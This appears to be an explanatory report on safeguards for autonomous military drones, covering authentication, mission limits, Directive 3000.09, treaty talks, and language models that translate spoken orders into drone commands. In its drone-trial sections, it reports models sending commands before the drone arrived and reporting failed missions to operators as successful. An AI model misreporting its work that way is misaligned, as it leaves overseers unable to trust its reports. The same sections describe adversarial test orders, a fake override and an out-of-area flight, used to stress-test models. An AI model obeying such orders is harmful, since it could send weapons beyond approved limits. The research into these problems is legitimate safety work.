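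How long a permission should last probably depends on what it allows. Weapon release could expire after ten minutes and steering after several hours, so that a jammed crew loses the weapons first and can still fly the drone home. NC2S puts all of a connection's permissions into one credential with one expiry time, so it would need a second credential for the weapons. NATO already has separate levels for payload and aircraft, which would be a suitable way to split the permissions.

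### Permitted messages with forbidden contents

NC2S grants permissions by message type. Orders to fly to a point inside the mission area and to a point 3 km outside it have the same type, so a station allowed to send one can also send the other. Order D therefore passes. Order E also passes, because changing a digit in a grid reference does not change the message type.

NATO's format shows how little a message's type restricts its contents. The steering message includes a position for the aircraft to circle. The standard requires receivers to reject out-of-range values, but the listed range for latitude runs from pole to pole, so the check catches corrupted data but accepts any real place on Earth.

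Message types can also be too broad to separate harmless actions from dangerous ones. MAVLink's general-purpose command message can carry many different instructions, each identified by a number in the message. A policy that allows this message type allows all of those instructions. To permit a camera command but not a release command, the drone has to check the number as well.

A more detailed credential could specify the permitted area or the maximum number of weapon releases. The drone would then need software to compare each order's coordinates with the area and to count the releases so far, so authorisation would include a parameter check.

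### The confused deputy

A program can also use its own valid permissions on behalf of someone who has none. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code for users, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

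One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler, not the user, opened the file, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the company's permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but it could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two kinds of authority, and the rules kept growing.

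Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a protected reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one, so the compiler could not overwrite that file on the user's behalf.

Ground control software can become a deputy in the same way. Suppose the video analyst in the example mission can't steer the drone but can send requests, such as "look at this crossroads", to the crew's planning program. The program turns the request into a steering order and sends it under the crew's credential. The drone finds a valid authentication code, a valid credential and a permitted message type. In effect, order C has succeeded, although the analyst's station never sent a steering message.

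An NC2S credential resembles a capability because it specifies a vehicle and the permitted operations together. But the station uses the same credential for everything it sends, so the drone can't determine whose request led to an order. The planning program could check the analyst's permissions before it acts. A stricter remedy is to keep the analyst's own credential attached to the request all the way to the drone, which would reject the steering order because that credential allows only monitoring. This makes messages longer and requires every program along the way to preserve the attachment. A crew member could still approve the request and send it as the crew's own order, which is often what the commander wants.

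Testing a few known cases can't establish that a program is free of this problem. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk developed what they call the first formal description of freedom from such attacks, for programs in a simplified language. Such a definition gives developers a property to prove about a program, which the informal analysis of NC2S does not.

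Passing on the requester's credential also works only if there is a request. The analyst might only report a radar vehicle at the crossroads, and the planning program might then decide to send the drone there. The analyst has given no order that could be refused for lack of permission, but a false report would still send the drone to the wrong place.

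## Mission parameters: which limits are required and which a machine can test

Order D passes authentication and authorisation because its only fault is its destination, which is 3 km outside the mission area. To catch the mistake, software has to compare the coordinates with a limit that somebody approved for this mission.

### What counts as a mission parameter

An approved limit counts as a mission parameter only if a computer can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a proposed action meets it. In the example mission, failing any one of the limits on area, time, number of releases, target type or distance from protected sites blocks a weapon release. The area and time limits also apply to the drone's flight, so a parameter check stops order D.

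An attack must also serve the commander's intent, which in the example is to let friendly aircraft cross the valley. It must also comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war. Rules of engagement are orders from higher command on when and how troops may use force. They usually cover a whole operation and often depend on terms such as "hostile act" that no sensor measures. The law of war binds every party to a conflict, and no commander can waive it. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

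Mission parameters can be stricter than the law but can't loosen it. The 500 m rule for protected sites forbids many attacks that would be lawful, but approving a larger area doesn't make every attack inside it lawful. An attack on the right radar vehicle at 06:05, five minutes after the time window closes, breaks a parameter even though it may be lawful and what the commander wanted. Order H, the attack on a crew that has surrendered, is unlawful even though it satisfies all five parameters.

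### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such limits is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other relevant constraints that match commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or request operator input.

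The directive names only time and area. Target types and the number of releases presumably fall under the "other" constraints. The directive gives no figures, and it doesn't require the weapon to carry a file of limits and check it. A munition that flies at 120 km/h with fuel for 15 minutes can't get more than 30 km from its launch point in still air, whatever its software does, and that might satisfy the requirement on area. The standard is also what people intend, which a weapon can't check directly. Planners have to turn the intention into numbers first, and they can get that wrong.

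Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Their approval covers particular algorithms, missions, environments and sets of targets, and a substantial change to any of these requires a new review. So a planner can't write whatever the software will accept. If the officials approved a drone for attacking radar vehicles in open country, a mission file that adds fuel lorries in a town may go beyond the approval, even though the drone would enforce the new file as reliably as the old one.

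Semi-autonomous weapons do not require this senior review, nor do operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed or unmanned vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. It also requires proof, before the weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behavior. These requirements conflict slightly, because a quick way to correct the software is also a quick way to change the limits. Updates and mission files therefore need at least the same authentication as attack orders.

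The directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers attacks on targets that commanders or operators did not intend. It also covers collateral damage (harm to people and things near the target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

This definition doesn't match the mission parameters. In order G, the radar vehicle is the intended target, so damage to the clinic beside it counts as an unintended engagement only if the damage exceeds what those standards allow. Measuring the distance to the clinic can't show whether it does. Order H hardly fits the definition, because the officer means to hit the people in the vehicle, unless a superior's intentions count instead of the officer's. A weapon that never caused an unintended engagement could therefore still carry out an unlawful attack.

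The directive doesn't require the lowest possible risk either. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, since a weapon that never fired would carry no such risk. The directive has one of the Pentagon's under secretaries oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no threshold itself.

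### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The new version must fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

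The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no new version appears to have been reported by early December. The department may have revised the directive without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. It is therefore unknown what a new version would change.

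Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. The United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights in the country where an incident happened, which gives adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon has fielded in haste. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze these risks. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies are briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory.

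Gallego's argument depends on what an update might remove, because the memorandum itself doesn't order any cut in testing. It calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it doesn't specify which barriers are unnecessary or include limits on time and area among the qualities it demands. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone with no boundary could meet that definition as long as its radio link works, so Gallego has some reason to ask whether geographic limits will remain.

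The memorandum also affects who may change a limit. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could presumably still sell a drone with a built-in restriction on targets, but couldn't tighten the restriction later without that approval.

Keeping a requirement in the directive doesn't guarantee that project teams follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know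 whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons that need senior review to have a monitoring regime before they are fielded. The survey doesn't establish a breach of that rule, because not all the projects were weapons and some were at an early stage. But the department would need monitoring to discover that a limit which worked in trials had stopped working in the field. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

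According to NDTV, the April targeting doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating each action, and it adds that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Software can check a human's order to attack, but when AI initiates the attack there may be no order to check, so the limits have to apply directly to what the vehicle is about to do. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

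Congress may change who tests the weapons. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a robotics command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates whether weapons under that office's oversight have passed realistic trials. A command that runs the trials for a drone it wants may be under pressure to accept a weaker result. Only the Senate's bill contained the provision, and in the autumn it was uncertain whether the final act would include it.

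### The Geneva talks

Countries have been negotiating similar limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding.

The draft text covers target types and an operation's duration, area and scale. Duration and area are the two constraints named in Directive 3000.09. Scale is close to the example mission's cap of two releases, and target types are close to its rule about radar vehicles. The American policy and the draft therefore overlap a good deal on which limits matter. Governments disagree more about whether these limits should be legally binding.

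The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

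The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Whether the drone in the example mission counts as targeting people would depend on how the ban is worded, because the drone may attack only vehicles, but a radar vehicle usually has a crew.

### Area, time and number of releases

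The five limits in the example mission differ in what the drone needs in order to test them.

| Limit | What the drone compares | What can make a "yes" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Coordinates with a boundary | A false position or a wrong boundary |
| Time | Its clock with the window | A wrong clock or time zone |
| Releases | A counter with the number two | A counter that restarts at zero |
| Target type | A recognition score with a threshold | An object that resembles a radar vehicle |
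| Protected sites | Distances with 500 m | A site missing from the list |

Testing the first three limits is a matter of measurement. Engineers can usually estimate the error in a measurement and leave a margin for it. If the drone's measured position may be wrong by up to 50 m, they can move the boundary inwards by 50 m on every side. This removes 1.6 km² of the 60 km² area, or less than 3 per cent. A margin covers only ordinary error, so it doesn't help against false satellite signals that shift the measured position by 3 km.

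The wording of a limit can cause more trouble than the measurement. "Inside the area" could refer to the drone, the aim point or everything the explosion might reach. The approved plan also has to specify the time zone and whether a time limit applies to release or impact. If the window closes at 06:00, a weapon released ten seconds earlier that falls for 40 seconds lands 30 seconds late. If the mission is in a country three hours ahead of Universal Time and the software reads a planned local start of 04:00 as Universal Time, the drone starts at 07:00 local time, when the roads are busier.

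A single drone can easily enforce a limit of two weapon releases if its memory survives a restart. The plan must still define what counts as a release. If the drone sends the release signal but the weapon sticks on its rack, counting the attempt is safer because the weapon may come loose later. Two drones that share a limit of two releases need a reliable link to keep a common count. If they don't have a reliable link, the planner can give each drone a limit of one, which preserves the total but may leave a weapon unused on a drone that finds no target.

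### Recognising a radar vehicle

The drone relies on a classifier to identify air-defence radar vehicles because no instrument measures whether an object is one. A classifier is software trained on examples to sort what a sensor detects into types. It typically gives each object a score, and the drone treats the object as a radar vehicle if the score exceeds a threshold. The machine can test whether the score exceeds the threshold, but an object that isn't a radar vehicle can also pass that test.

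The share of flagged vehicles that are not real targets depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the area contains three radar vehicles and 200 other vehicles, and the classifier recognises 95 per cent of radar vehicles and mislabels 2 per cent of the others. If the drone looks at every vehicle once, it will on average flag 2.85 radar vehicles and four others, so nearly six in ten of the flagged vehicles would not be radar vehicles. If the classifier mislabelled only 0.1 per cent of the others, that share would fall to about 7 per cent. Raising the classifier's threshold reduces mislabelling, but it also makes the classifier miss more real radars.

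Proving such a low rate takes many tests. If a classifier makes no mistakes on about 3,000 independent examples of other vehicles, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it mislabels fewer than 0.1 per cent of them. The result holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test. Snow or smoke can change the rate, and an enemy has a strong incentive to build decoys. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.

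The classifier's errors also matter more when the drone chooses its own targets. Under the directive, a type of vehicle is not a "specific target group", so a drone that may attack any radar vehicle it finds is an autonomous weapon, and the classifier's output determines what it hits. If the crew picks one particular vehicle, the classifier only confirms their choice. If the crew and the classifier would each wrongly accept 2 per cent of other vehicles, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 0.04 per cent of them. The actual figure may well be higher, because the crew and the classifier often rely on the same video, and both could mistake a lorry with a mast for a radar vehicle.

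Even an imperfect classifier can catch order E, in which software changes a digit of the target's grid reference. The new aim point is probably an empty field or a house. A drone that looks at the aim point before releasing a weapon will find no radar vehicle there and refuse. This works only if the drone can see the aim point, so it doesn't help when the drone releases a weapon through cloud on coordinates alone.

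### 500 metres from every site on a list

A machine can easily calculate the distance from an aim point to each listed site. But a "yes" means only that no listed site is within 500 m, so order G passes because the clinic near its aim point is not listed.

A target at a random place in the area has about a 1.3 per cent chance of lying within 500 m of any given site (the 0.8 km² circle divided by 60 km²). With five unlisted sites scattered at random, the chance that at least one is too close is about 6 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, since clinics and military vehicles both tend to be near roads and towns.

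Software can check a list's age and signature, and could block a drone from attacking with a list more than a day old. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a clinic can open in an hour, and even a new list can omit a building that nobody reported. Software could also check camera images for ambulances or medical emblems near the target, but this again relies on a classifier that makes errors, and a clinic in an ordinary house may show no emblem.

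The list must also describe each site accurately. If it records a 300 m long hospital as a single point at its centre, an aim point 500 m from that point may be only 350 m from the nearest ward. Storing the building's outline easily fixes this.

### "Proportionate" and "hostile"

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate part of the harm, for example by counting the people it detects within 50 m of the aim point. The advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on events far from the drone. Destroying the radar brings a large advantage if aircraft will cross the valley at dawn, but a much smaller one if a second radar covers the same ground or if jamming would be enough.

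Civilian deaths and military advantage also have no common unit. A programmer could write a rule that blocks any attack in which expected civilian deaths exceed some constant times the military advantage. Somebody would then have to choose the constant and put a number on the advantage, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to automate.

Whether a target is "hostile" often depends on what people are about to do. A receiver can detect that a radar has switched from searching the sky to tracking one aircraft, but not whether the crew is about to launch a missile or is practising on an airliner. Similarly, a man with a rifle beside the vehicle may be its guard or a farmer.

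A machine's answers about these terms are also harder to test than its answers about "radar vehicle". Investigators can inspect a wreck to establish whether it was a radar vehicle, and engineers can use enough of these findings to estimate the classifier's error rate. But two competent commanders with the same facts can disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. Engineers can measure how often software agrees with a panel of officers, but that doesn't establish whether the software is right. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires.

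Machines can probably make part of these judgements. US forces already use a standard method to estimate collateral damage before many strikes, and commanders can set an expected number of civilian casualties above which a more senior officer has to decide. Ships carry defensive guns that treat an object as hostile when it approaches at missile speed on a collision course. Directive 3000.09 exempts such systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people, so the Pentagon evidently accepts a measurable substitute for "hostile" in some settings. The substitute works at sea because few harmless things fly at a ship that fast, but no equally clear sign identifies a threat on a village road.

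This argument is more convincing for rules that forbid an attack than for rules that permit one. A drone that does not fire when its camera detects anyone on foot within 100 m will prevent some disproportionate attacks, and its mistakes will mostly be missed opportunities to attack. But an attack may still be disproportionate when the camera detects nobody, because people may be indoors. Crews may also come to treat every attack below a numerical limit as already approved.

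A commander can also make the judgement before launch and use measurable limits to preserve the conditions it depends on. If the commander decides that an attack is proportionate because the road beside the radar is empty, the decision holds only while the road stays empty. A tight time limit leaves less time for the situation to change. If civilian vehicles pass at random, one every five minutes on average, the chance that none will pass is about 82 per cent over the next minute and about 14 per cent over the next ten.

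## Translation: whether the machine's order says what the human's order said

Commanders give orders in sentences, but a drone can compare an attack order with its mission parameters only once the order consists of coordinates, times and codes. A planner or a program therefore has to convert it. Authentication can't detect errors in this conversion, because the ground control station calculates the tag or signature from the finished message. If the conversion introduces a wrong grid reference, the message will still pass authentication.

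One way to reduce the risk is to write orders in a language so restricted that the commander and the vehicle can use the same document, which leaves little to translate. People can test these orders thoroughly, but the language can't express everything a commander might want. Another way is to let a language model translate ordinary speech or writing and then check the result. The model accepts any sentence, but nobody can test all the sentences it might receive.

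### A mission language for people and vehicles

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, including Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee, developed a restricted language for unmanned vehicles, mainly small submarines. They modelled it on the orders that navies give to ships, which list tasks that any trained crew can carry out and the restrictions that apply along the way. The group wants an operator to be able to answer for what a vehicle does, and sets three conditions for that:

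- The operator understands the whole order and can follow it from one task to the next.
- The vehicle executes the order that the operator approved, so nothing can change its meaning between approval and execution.
- The order contains only tasks that the vehicle can reliably perform. The vehicle must also recognise when it can't complete a task or is about to break a restriction.

In a common arrangement, the operator approves a text or a map display, and software then generates the vehicle's commands from it. The rule against changes of meaning does not allow this arrangement.

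The Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) stores an order as labelled fields in XML, a text format that both people and programs can read. It has a fixed set of goals, such as searching an area, taking a sample or meeting another vehicle. A search goal specifies the area, the depth range and the required probability of finding a target, but the vehicle's software chooses the route.

In the group's later designs, each goal ends in success, failure or an imminent breach of a constraint, and the order specifies what the vehicle does next in each case. Separating imminent breaches from failures is useful because they may need different responses. A submarine that finds nothing in one area can try the next, but one that is about to enter a shipping lane may need to leave.

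### A search-and-sample mission

One of the group's published missions sends an unmanned submarine to search two areas, take a water or seabed sample and meet another vehicle. Leaving out the constraint exits, the order looks like this:

| Goal | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
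| 4. Meet the other vehicle in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort |

Six constraints apply to all or part of the mission. For most of the mission, for example, the submarine must stay either at least 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 m deep. It must also be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 m and must keep 1,000 m away from any it detects. If the search of area A is about to break a constraint, the submarine goes straight to the meeting in area C.

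The order contains no loops, so a person can rehearse every possible course of the mission. With two exits per goal, there are 18 sequences of outcomes. With the third exit there are more, but still fewer than 100. In the group's test program, a person plays the vehicle. The program announces a goal, the person types whether it succeeded, failed or met a constraint, and the program moves to the next goal. At 30 seconds per sequence, a planner could go through all of them in under an hour.

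Rehearsal can't test everything that could happen within a goal. A search that backtracks around obstacles contains loops, so it might never end, and nobody can rehearse it on every possible seabed. The group therefore proposes a time limit. A search that exceeds it counts as a failure, and the order already has an exit for failures.

### Form, logic and meaning

Software can check such an order in two ways before the mission. A syntactic check tests whether the order has the right form, for instance whether every required field is present and contains the right type of value. A logical check tests whether the parts of the order are consistent with each other.

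For the logical check, the group wrote a mission ontology, a formal list of concepts and the rules that connect them. A program called a reasoner applies these rules to an order. For instance, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and every other goal must be reachable from it. A vehicle may perform a mission only if it can accomplish every goal and recognise a breach of every constraint. If a submarine's sonar can't detect ships at 5,000 m, the search-and-sample mission is not valid for that submarine, even if the order is well formed.

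The published mission meets the rules on structure. It has one starting goal, the submarine can reach the other four, and every path ends. But some faults could get through the logical check. One rule allows each exit at most one successor rather than requiring exactly one, so a goal with no instruction for failure would satisfy it. A rehearsal would catch this because the sequence would stop at that goal.

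The software standard behind the ontology also treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If nobody has recorded whether a submarine can detect ships at 5,000 m, the reasoner doesn't conclude that it can't. The group had trouble using this standard to express the rule about recognising every constraint, and left the ban on loops to separate software. For an armed vehicle, the separate software should assume the vehicle lacks any ability that isn't recorded.

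None of these checks compares the order with what its author meant. In the table above, a submarine that finds nothing in area A still searches area B and meets the other vehicle. If it searches area A successfully but can't take the sample, it goes straight home and leaves the other vehicle waiting. The planner may have had a good reason for this, such as a damaged sampling arm that makes further work pointless, or it may be a mistake. The order is logically valid either way, so only a person who knows the plan would notice a mistake.

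In another of the group's examples, the description of a search order gives a depth of 25 to 50 m, but the machine-readable version sets 25 to 75 m. Both ranges are valid and keep the submarine below 20 m, so neither the syntactic check nor the depth constraint would reject the wrong one. The same example has a position field labelled "y" where a reader would expect "longitude". A syntactic check would catch that unless the format defines a field called "y".

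### A hospital ship that emits a warship's signals

In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) applied the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates and responding to a decoy. Planners write the order in a form that people and machines can read, test its logic and run it in a simulation, repeating these steps until the order is ready to use.

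In the decoy mission, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. If the unmanned systems respond immediately with a swarm attack, they hit friendly or neutral shipping, which the report calls a war crime. In the other version, constraints hold the attack until a person has confirmed the ship's identity and authorised lethal force.

An order without these constraints could still be logically valid, because the reasoner checks only the restrictions that someone wrote down. The simulation can expose the omission only if someone thinks to include a deceptive hospital ship. The method is therefore better at finding contradictions in an order than at finding constraints the planner didn't think of.

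Brutzman and colleagues also propose signing and encrypting the mission document itself. If the commander signs the order that the vehicle will execute, there is no unprotected conversion between signing and execution. But the vehicle's software determines what "search area A" involves. An update that changes the search routine changes what the order does without altering the document or invalidating the signature. Approval should therefore cover a particular software version as well as the order.

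The evidence from real vehicles is limited. The group's submarines, Phoenix and Aries, carried out missions in Monterey Bay, and the later missions included branches for success and failure. The group added the constraint exit afterwards and developed it in simulation.

Phoenix chose its actions differently, deriving them from a set of rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the group had no way to prove that the rules would never contradict each other. It concluded that AI reasoning doesn't belong at the top level of mission control. It would accept AI within a single goal, because the order already specifies what happens if that goal fails. That safeguard depends on the vehicle recognising the failure, which is a weak point in experiments with language models.

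### Language models that command drones

Speaking is faster than filling in goals and constraints, especially for someone who controls many vehicles. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest with a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of drones in plain language. Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI's role in the contest would be limited to turning spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not include operating the drones, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. Even in that limited role, getting one digit of a coordinate wrong can move an attack by a kilometre.

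Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, tested how well language models carry out such orders. They built a server that sits between the drone and the model, which they describe as an "untrusted commander". The model reads a request in English and chooses from 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a coordinate. The server checks each choice against limits on area, altitude and speed before sending a MAVLink command.

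The researchers wrote ten missions, each a short paragraph of plain English. Eight are ordinary tasks, such as hovering, flying a square or surveying an area. The other two call for dangerous commands and count as successes only if those commands never reach the drone. One asks the model to fly the drone 50 km away, far outside its permitted area, and the other is a fake emergency override.

The researchers checked the wording of the request in 1,975 recorded trials. In 1,874 of them, the model received exactly the published text, and in the rest it received the same text with different values filled in. The scored results cover 1,037 trials, of which 914 succeeded and 123 failed. Real drones were used in 27 of the scored trials.

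The drone stayed inside its permitted area in all 110 trials of the 50 km order in the main simulation tests. The models refused the order in 48 trials, and the server blocked their attempts to carry it out in the other 62. A parameter check can therefore stop a bad conversion without interpreting the original sentence, if the result lies outside a limit.

A mistake within the limits is harder to catch. One mission requires the model to hold the drone steady for "about ten seconds". In 110 simulated flights, the hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 came within two seconds of the target. The models had no clock, so they could make time pass only by sending more requests to the server. All 110 flights counted as successes because the scoring tested altitude and landing but not duration. The same weakness could be fatal if the order were to wait two minutes for a lorry to leave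 before attacking.

In 20 of the failures, the models treated an accepted command as a completed one. The server confirmed that it had accepted an order to fly somewhere, and the model sent the next order before the drone arrived. The models reported all 20 missions to the operator as successful.

The models reported success in 62 of the 123 failed trials. In 30 of those 62, they repeated a false success message from the server. One model reported that its mission was complete in the same message that gave a position 1,209 m from the launch point. An operator who relies on the model's summary may therefore be misinformed about both the order and what happened.

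### Correct numbers with the wrong reference

Some conversion errors in the study came from ordinary software. Drone programs can measure altitude from sea level or from the take-off point, and some measure distance downwards instead of upwards. Ramos Silva and Burke report that, five times in their code, mixing these up turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. If the take-off point is 300 m above sea level, for example, a drone that treats the 20 m as height above sea level will aim for a point 280 m below the ground.

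The battery level caused a similar problem. A software library's documentation gave the level as a fraction between 0 and 1, but in tests with one autopilot the library returned 77.0 for a battery that was 77 per cent full. A rule that sends the drone home when the level falls to 0.25 would not take effect in time. The researchers corrected the conversion and added tests for it.

In both cases, someone who compared only the digits would have found no mistake, so the order has to include the unit and the reference point. "Altitude 20" is incomplete, but the receiving program can check "20 m above the take-off point".

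### What the drone trials can support

The results are good for simple flights. Eight of the eleven main model configurations completed at least 90 per cent of their trials across six of the ordinary missions on ArduPilot, and seven did so on PX4. Models from five companies also completed a new task on real drones running each autopilot, although some needed several attempts.

These success rates are probably slightly too high, because the researchers changed four test or scoring settings after some flights, each time making success easier. They disclosed the changes and estimated that the largest scoring change affected only three trials. More importantly, the drones were unarmed and none of the missions required identifying a military target, so the rates are weak evidence about attack orders.

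Long missions went worse, with only three of nine scored trials succeeding when models supervised a 16-waypoint survey. In a separate test without a language model, the server uploaded a 37.8-minute survey to the drone's autopilot. The drone completed all 19 items in the plan even though the controlling program was disconnected for four minutes.

The two approaches could be combined by having a language model draft an order in a restricted mission language. Ordinary software would check the order's form and logic, and the vehicle would execute the approved version. The model's mistakes would be in a fixed document that people could inspect before launch. The vehicle would also report progress from its own records, so the operator wouldn't depend on the model's account. Somebody would still have to check that the draft matched the original order.

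### A second model as judge

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) used one language model to turn orders into commands and another to check them. They simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, a ground vehicle and a robot. For each order, a program retrieves the three rules with the most similar wording. The first model receives the order, these rules and the state of each vehicle, and produces a list of commands. The second model decides whether the commands comply with the rules. After the vehicles have moved, it also checks whether they did what the commands required.

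The researchers tested four small open models on the same ten orders, using two measures of success. A "strict" success required the vehicles to carry out every necessary action and follow every rule. A "hybrid" success depended on the judge's verdict, which could allow for minor differences. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, scored 100 per cent on both measures and took an average of 4.17 seconds per order. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80 per cent on the hybrid measure and 70 per cent on the strict one.

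Ten orders are too few to establish that a model is reliable. Even a model that fails a quarter of the time would get all ten right about one time in 18. The simulation also had no sensor noise, communication delays or enemy interference.

A bigger problem is that the same model, given different instructions, both wrote the plans and judged them. If a model misinterprets a phrase when writing a plan, it may well do so again when judging the plan. Using the judge's verdict to measure success can therefore hide such errors, and it also makes failures hard to interpret. Qwen-2.5-7B scored zero on the hybrid measure in three of five categories, which could mean that it wrote bad plans, judged good plans too harshly, or both.

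One of the orders was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", although a rule required at least one vehicle at each gate. Some models followed the order and left the other gates unguarded. Solanki and colleagues note that the hybrid measure could still accept this outcome if it met the general aim of monitoring the checkpoint. Such flexibility would defeat the purpose of a limit like "no more than two weapon releases". Ordinary software can count vehicles or weapon releases, so checking those rules doesn't require a judge model.

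### When both models make the same mistake

How much it helps to have a second model check the translation depends on how often both models fail on the same order. Suppose a translator gets 2 per cent of orders wrong and a judge misses 10 per cent of bad translations. If their errors are unrelated, 0.2 per cent of orders get through with a mistake. If half of the translator's errors come from misunderstandings that the judge shares and never catches, and the judge still misses 10 per cent of the rest, the figure rises to 1.1 per cent.

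Two models can also fail together because they receive the same incomplete information. The checkpoint system retrieves rules whose wording is similar to the order's. An order to "attack the radar vehicle at this grid reference" shares almost no words with a rule to "keep weapons 500 m from protected sites". If other rules match the order more closely, the system may not give the rule about protected sites to either the planner or the judge. The example mission has only five limits, so a designer could avoid this problem by supplying all of them every time.

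A model from a different developer would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, but it might have learned from much of the same text. It could also rely on the same speech recogniser, map or list of protected sites. The designer should therefore check both models against answers that people have prepared independently and measure how often both are wrong on the same order, because each model's separate accuracy doesn't show this.

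### Whether people can check a formal order

People could check formal orders instead of a judge model, but they may not be good at it either. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)* (2023). STL stands for signal temporal logic, a mathematical notation for requirements over time, such as "always stay away from the opponent and reach the flag within 20 steps".

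The researchers recruited 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants saw sets of rules for a simulated robot playing capture the flag on a grid and had to decide whether the rules would keep the robot safe and allow it to complete its task. Some saw formulas, while others saw the same rules in words or as a decision tree.

On average, participants answered only 45 per cent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to accept the rules they were shown, so they did better on valid sets than on faulty ones. This bias is dangerous in someone approving an attack order, because accepting a faulty order is usually worse than rejecting a good one. People familiar with formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

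In a 2024 follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this with active learning, in which participants work through problems instead of only studying the rules. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, but the groups with active learning did not do significantly better than the group without it, so the higher average doesn't show that the training worked.

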